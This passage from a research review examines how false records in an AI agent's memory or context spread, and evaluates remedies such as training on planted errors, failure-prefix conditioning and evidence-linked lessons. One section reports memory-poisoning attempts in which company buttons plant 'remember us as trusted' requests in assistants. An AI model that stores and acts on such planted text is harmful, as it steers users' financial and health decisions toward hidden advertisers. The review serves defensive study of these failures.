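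These outcomes don't by themselves show that memory was the cause. Anthropic's staff goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and customers can talk an agent into a bad price within one conversation, even if it has stored nothing. To attribute a bad decision to the agent's notes, an investigator would have to find a false entry, show that the agent read it before deciding, and check that the agent decides differently without that entry.

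An agent's notes can also fail by leaving out its doubts. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, by ndwang, describes a card-playing agent that keeps its own knowledge base. In this game, an enemy with enough "doom" dies at the end of its turn, after it has attacked. The agent sometimes got this right, sometimes expected the enemy to die before attacking, and sometimes said it was confused. It never recorded the confusion, so it had no warning in later games. It also never tested the rule, although watching a single turn closely would have settled the question. The paraphrased reasoning in von Recum and colleagues' experiments had a similar defect.

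### A correction rejected as a duplicate

Faults in the software around the model can also keep a false record in place. AAIF describes a study in which Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, their own shared-memory service, while it was serving several customers. The service checked new records for duplicates before it checked for contradictions, so a record that contradicted an older one could be rejected as a duplicate instead of replacing it.

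In the accounts example, the memory might hold "Payment to the British supplier is due on 6 May." If someone then submits the same sentence with the date corrected to 5 June, the software might discard the correction and keep the error because the two sentences are nearly identical.

Margalit and colleagues also found that one way of looking up a record initially bypassed a limit on what individual agents could read, though customers' data remained separate. They found both faults in a working product through testing, but did not show that either harmed anyone. The study covers only one service.

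### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

Businesses have tried to advertise by influencing the memory of consumer assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes website buttons that offer to summarise a page but also ask the visitor's assistant to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links that appeared in email. The requests came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminals. The companies included health and financial services, and one request promoted a security firm.

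If the assistant complies, its later advice may favour the company without the user knowing why. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, commits millions to a cloud provider that the assistant strongly recommends. Microsoft's other examples of harm are also invented, including one of a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency.

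Microsoft counted attempts. A planted record must be stored, retrieved and used before it can change the advice someone receives, and Microsoft reports no success rate for any of these steps. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The figure of 50 is the number of different wordings, each of which could have reached one person or thousands. The researchers looked at links in email, so they would have missed buttons that people came across only on websites.

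Laboratory results can't fill this gap. Pulipaka and colleagues tested assistants that read an attacker's document, but in these cases the request arrives as though the user had typed it, which gives the assistant more reason to obey. But the companies' wording was also much cruder than the text an automated search produced for those tests.

Microsoft says that its Copilot assistant filters out known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. This is encouraging, but Microsoft was assessing its own product and doesn't say how many cases it tried. Separating instructions from outside content may also help less than usual here, because clicking the button sends a company's text as the user's own message.

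Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but AAIF warns that a deleted memory's contents can remain in a summary or user profile. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This is probably a weaker check, because the assistant would answer with the planted memory still in its context. Self-checks by Wu and colleagues' financial agents failed for a similar reason. A user could learn more by switching memory off and asking the original question again several times, which is close to researchers' clean-context comparison.

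## Trials of remedies

The remedies in earlier sections are mostly meant to keep errors out of the context, for example by filtering an agent's memory or trimming its history. Because some errors will still get in, researchers have also trained models to recover from them and given agents a way to check stored lessons against the evidence behind them.

### Training with planted wrong answers

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three of the small models from their study, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions, rewarding correct answers. One version of the training used ordinary prompts. Another added wrong answers to the prompts, and a model that copied them earned no reward.

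After training on school science questions, the models also took two harder academic tests, one of graduate-level science and one of general knowledge. After training on questions about what people think and feel, they took two other tests of social reasoning. In every test, the context contained either a wrong suggestion from the user or three earlier turns with a wrong answer. The table averages results over the three models and the three tests in each subject.

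| Error in the context | Subject | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong turns | Academic | 40.4% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Three wrong turns | Social | 34.6% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| Wrong suggestion by the user | Academic | 40.9% | 35.1% | 50.7% |
| Wrong suggestion by the user | Social | 25.3% | 30.2% | 53.8% |

Nam and colleagues report that training with planted errors raised accuracy relative to ordinary training by 43% when the context contained incorrect turns by the model, and by 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer. The results in their table work out to average gains of 15.5 and 19.6 percentage points, or relative gains of 38% and 60%, so the 43% may come from a different set of runs.

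Most of the improvement was in social reasoning. On the academic tests, Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, scored slightly lower on average after training with planted errors than after ordinary training. Comparing against ordinary training can also exaggerate the benefit, because ordinary training sometimes did harm. When the user suggested a wrong answer to school science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% before any training, 14.4% after ordinary training and 91.5% after training with planted errors. Of the 77-point gain over ordinary training, 57 points only make up for the harm that ordinary training did.

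A model could also do well on these tests without judging the planted answer. If the suggested option was wrong in every training example, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the context suggests. Gemma-2-2B's results on the graduate-level science questions fit this explanation. After training with planted errors, it got 14.1% right with no planted answer but 33.8% after three wrong turns, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the other three options. The planted turns may also have shown the model how to format its answers, since 14.1% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among all four. A test with correct suggestions would show whether the models reject those too. An accounts agent that did so would ignore its manager's corrections to a date.

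Training with planted errors did little for self-correction. In a separate test, each model attempted each question three times, with its own earlier attempts in the context and no feedback. By the third attempt at the graduate-level questions, the advantage over ordinary training was 8 points in Gemma-2-2B and 1 point, or about two of the 198 questions, in each of the other two models. On a set of social questions, the advantage was between 0 and 2 points.

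### Training from failed attempts

The planted answers in that training were artificial. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used a model's own failures instead. They wanted to keep improving a model on problems it already solves nearly every time. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than average. If every attempt is right, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing. The strength of the training signal is proportional to

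√(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, but only 0.09 when 127 out of 128 do.

Kim and colleagues had a thinking model with 1.5 billion weights attempt 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times each. It failed between one and seven times on 2,147 of the problems. For each of these, they cut one failed attempt off at nine different points and measured how often the model recovered from each. They then prefilled the scratchpad with the opening that gave a success rate closest to 50% and trained the model to finish from there. They call this method failure-prefix conditioning.

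Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%. A second round, with fresh failures from the improved model, raised the average to 45.0%.

To measure recovery, the researchers used 131 problems that every model compared sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from parts of its own failed and successful attempts. The table shows accuracy when models started from scratch and when they continued from the first 30% of an attempt.

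| Model | No opening | Opening of a failed attempt | Opening of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| After training on new problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| After failure-prefix conditioning | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The original model lost 12.0 points of accuracy when it was given the opening of a failed attempt, but only 6.5 points after failure-prefix conditioning. The model trained on new problems lost 16.9 points, although it was about as accurate overall as the conditioned model, so general improvement in mathematics does not explain the difference.

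Differences in the openings might explain the result, because each model continued from its own attempts. If failure-prefix conditioning delays a model's mistakes, more of its openings would still be sound at the 30% mark. Having every model continue from the same openings would rule this out. Using real failures is still a strength, since models often recover more easily from planted errors than from their own.

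Failure-prefix conditioning also reduced the benefit of a correct opening, from 20.0 points to 12.1. Kim and colleagues call this trade-off mild, but whether it is worth making depends on how often the opening is wrong. Compared with the original model, the trained one scored 8.6 points higher after a failed opening and 4.8 points lower after a successful one. If w is the share of openings that come from failed attempts, the trained model does better overall when

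8.6 × w > 4.8 × (1 − w), which means w > 4.8 / 13.4 ≈ 36%

By these figures, a model that mostly continues from correct work would do better without the training. The same might be true of an agent with a well-filtered memory, although reading a retrieved record differs from continuing a half-written scratchpad.

Preparing the training data took about 5.3 billion tokens, which the researchers estimate they could reduce to about 0.75 billion by sampling less. Cutting every failed attempt in half, instead of searching for the best opening, gave almost the same average accuracy (44.3%). They tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

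Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, had tried a similar method with artificial errors. They adapted it from RECAP, a method for training models to recover from unsafe reasoning. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step with one subtle error. One such step gave each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n, which would make each angle of a square 360 degrees.

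In one trial, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems and tested it on 100 others. When the solution began with a flawed step, the model got 24% right after training on a mixture of errors, compared with 19% after ordinary training and 20% before any training. Without a flawed step, it got 41% right after either kind of training. Training only on reasoning errors, such as misapplied rules, gave 23% on the flawed problems, and training only on calculation errors gave 21%.

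The difference between 19% and 24% is five problems, though the abstract describes the higher score as substantially better. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap prevents strong conclusions. Their result is weak evidence of a real benefit. None of the three training studies tested an agent that retrieves flawed records from memory.

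### Lessons linked to their evidence

Even a model that treats its lessons as possibly wrong needs evidence to check them against. For example, the accounts agent's lesson "This supplier writes dates with the month first" doesn't show that it came from a misread invoice. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes WikiTrace, a memory system that links each lesson to the trajectory it was drawn from.

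To build WikiTrace's memory, a model reads each past attempt and whether it succeeded. It then writes up to three lessons and a short account of why the attempt succeeded or failed. Each lesson includes what to do, when it applies, and links to the account and the full trajectory. WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes lessons, so it avoids the repeated rewriting that made lessons worse in Dylan Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

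For a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and can open their sources as files. It is instructed to open the sources when a lesson lacks necessary details, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight task sets from five benchmarks, covering household chores, science experiments, crafting in the game Minecraft, everyday apps and customer service. For each benchmark, they used 38 to 54 earlier attempts to build the memory. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons but no links, and 90.2 with the links. Three existing lesson systems scored between 80.3 and 81.7.

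Most of the improvement over no memory therefore came from the lessons themselves, and the links added 3.2 points. With a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the links added 1.8 points on three of the task sets.

Reading the evidence may not account for all of the 3.2 points. The version without links also lacked the instruction to check lessons, and that instruction alone could make an agent more careful. In the household, science and crafting tasks, even in runs where the agent with links never opened a source, it scored higher than the version without them and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Testing an agent that is told to treat lessons sceptically but has no sources to open would separate the two effects.

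Opening a source seemed to help most when the agent did so because it was blocked or doubted a lesson. In those cases it scored 10.4 points higher than the version without links, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to open sources, so these runs may have differed in other ways too.

Adding the links to the lessons raised the cost per task by 17% on average. The agent receives every lesson at the start, so with thousands of lessons it would need a way to search them, which the researchers did not test.

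An agent may also have no reason to follow a link. The accounts agent's first payment ended with a confirmation, so its software would probably record the attempt as a success. The resulting lesson is detailed enough to act on, and no other lesson contradicts it if the agent has misread every date the same way. The payment tool accepts the wrong date, so no action fails either. The agent would have no instruction to open the trajectory, even though the issue date in it proves the lesson wrong. WikiTrace's tests avoided part of this problem by supplying the true outcome of every past attempt.

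### Harm and chance

The researchers also counted newly solved and newly failed tasks separately, using two rates:

gain = P(success with memory | failure without memory)

regression rate = P(failure with memory | success without memory)

They ran each task three times without memory and used the majority outcome to decide whether it counted as a success or a failure.

The regression rate, the share of normally solved tasks that the agent failed, was 6.5% for the lessons without links and 4.5% with them. These percentages give equal weight to each of the eight task sets. In each trial, the agent failed about 39 of the 649 tasks it normally solved without the links and 26 with them. Memory may not have caused all of these failures, because the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had normally solved when the researchers ran it again without memory.

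An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task each time it tries. The chance that it succeeds in at least two of three runs is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

The task will therefore usually count as solvable without memory. But the agent still has a 20% chance of failing it on the next run, even if its memory has no effect.

With either version of WikiTrace's lessons, the agent failed these tasks less often than it did on a rerun without memory, so a regression rate of 6.5% is not evidence of net harm. The evidence is clearest for the version with links, the only system whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the rerun's. The existing lesson systems had regression rates about as high as the rerun's or higher.

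Chance also inflates gains, because an agent sometimes solves a task on a fourth run after failing most of the first three. After subtracting the gain from the rerun, the researchers found gains of 35 percentage points with links, 27 without them and 7 to 14 for the existing systems.

A study that counts newly failed tasks without such a rerun will overstate the harm from memory. But memory may have done harm even if its regression rate is no higher than the rerun's. Some lessons could make the agent fail while others make it more reliable, and the rate reflects only their net effect.

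### Tracing failures to lessons

To look for failures caused by memory, the researchers took tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with one of five memory systems, including WikiTrace with and without links. This gave 355 failures. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, looked for the first difference that led to the failure, and assigned a cause.

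| Cause according to the judge | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson or other memory item | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a sound item where the item does not hold | 41 | 12% |
| It misread or overextended a sound item | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a sound item and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

The judge thus traced 52% of the failures to something in memory, but only 20% to an item that was wrong. If these labels are right, a perfect filter for wrong lessons would have prevented at most a fifth of the failures. Many of the others came from how the agent used a sound lesson.

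One of the wrong lessons was that a household task requiring the agent to examine an object under a lamp ends once the object is next to the lit lamp. The lesson came from an attempt in which a pencil lay beside the lit lamp from the fourth step, but the task ended only at the eighth, when the agent picked the pencil up. That attempt contained enough evidence to correct the lesson. An agent with this lesson turned on a lamp next to a vase, declared the task finished and failed.

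Memory items that were wrong or applied where they did not hold accounted for 26 failures without WikiTrace's links and 13 with them. This fits the idea that reading the source helps an agent reject bad items.

These counts depend heavily on the judge. It relied partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal what led to a decision. The runs were also independent, so they would have differed at some point even with the same context. The judge's instructions required some sign that the agent had followed a particular item, not just a shared topic. But in a memory full of lessons, a judge may still find one that matches a chance mistake.

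The researchers could estimate how often the judge wrongly blames a lesson by giving it failed runs from an agent without memory, together with a memory that the agent never saw. Any lesson the judge blamed would be a false alarm.

### Comparing the remedies

Pruning lessons is another possible remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested AutoRefine, an existing system that prunes its stored lessons. It did better than plain storage of lessons in one of six settings and worse in four. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

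The table compares the trials in this section with remedies from earlier sections. The figures come from different models, tasks and baselines, so they cannot show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Tested on | Effect | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with planted wrong answers (Nam and colleagues) | Three small models, multiple-choice questions | Average accuracy 15.5 to 19.6 points above ordinary training | Extra training on questions with known answers | Self-correction, and possible distrust of correct suggestions |
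| Failure-prefix conditioning (Kim and colleagues) | One small thinking model, mathematics | Loss from a failed opening falls from 12.0 to 6.5 points | Up to 5.3 billion tokens to prepare the data, and less benefit from correct openings | Larger models and other subjects |
| Training on flawed first steps (Amjith and colleagues) | One small model, 100 mathematics problems | 24% against 19%, within the margin of error | Extra training with artificial errors | Whether the benefit is real |
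| Lessons with links to trajectories (*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*) | Agents on five benchmarks | Average score of 90.2 against 87.0 without links | 17% more per task | Large memories, and wrong lessons that give no reason to check |
| Thinking (Sinha and colleagues) | Qwen3 models, running totals | Removes self-conditioning | More tokens per step | Wrong answers to the question the model must solve again |
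| Trimming the history (Sinha and colleagues) | Gemma3-12B, running totals | The model sustains the task for longer | Loss of old material that the agent may need | Errors that have already changed something outside the context |
| Self-checks (Sinha and colleagues) | Gemma3 and Qwen3 models, running totals | Some improvement in early turns for Gemma3, little for Qwen3 | A context that fills up sooner | Mistakes in the check itself |
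| Filtering stored attempts (Xiong and colleagues) | Three agents | Medical agent succeeds in 38.9% of tasks with a true-answer check, against 13.0% when it stores everything | Known answers or a reliable judge | Records that go out of date, and errors that the judge shares |
| Discarding lessons after use (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou) | Two models, household chores and online shopping | Success rate 3 to 28 points higher than with stored lessons | New guidance for each task that needs it, though fewer model calls overall than the other memory designs | Mistakes that remain in the stored trajectories |
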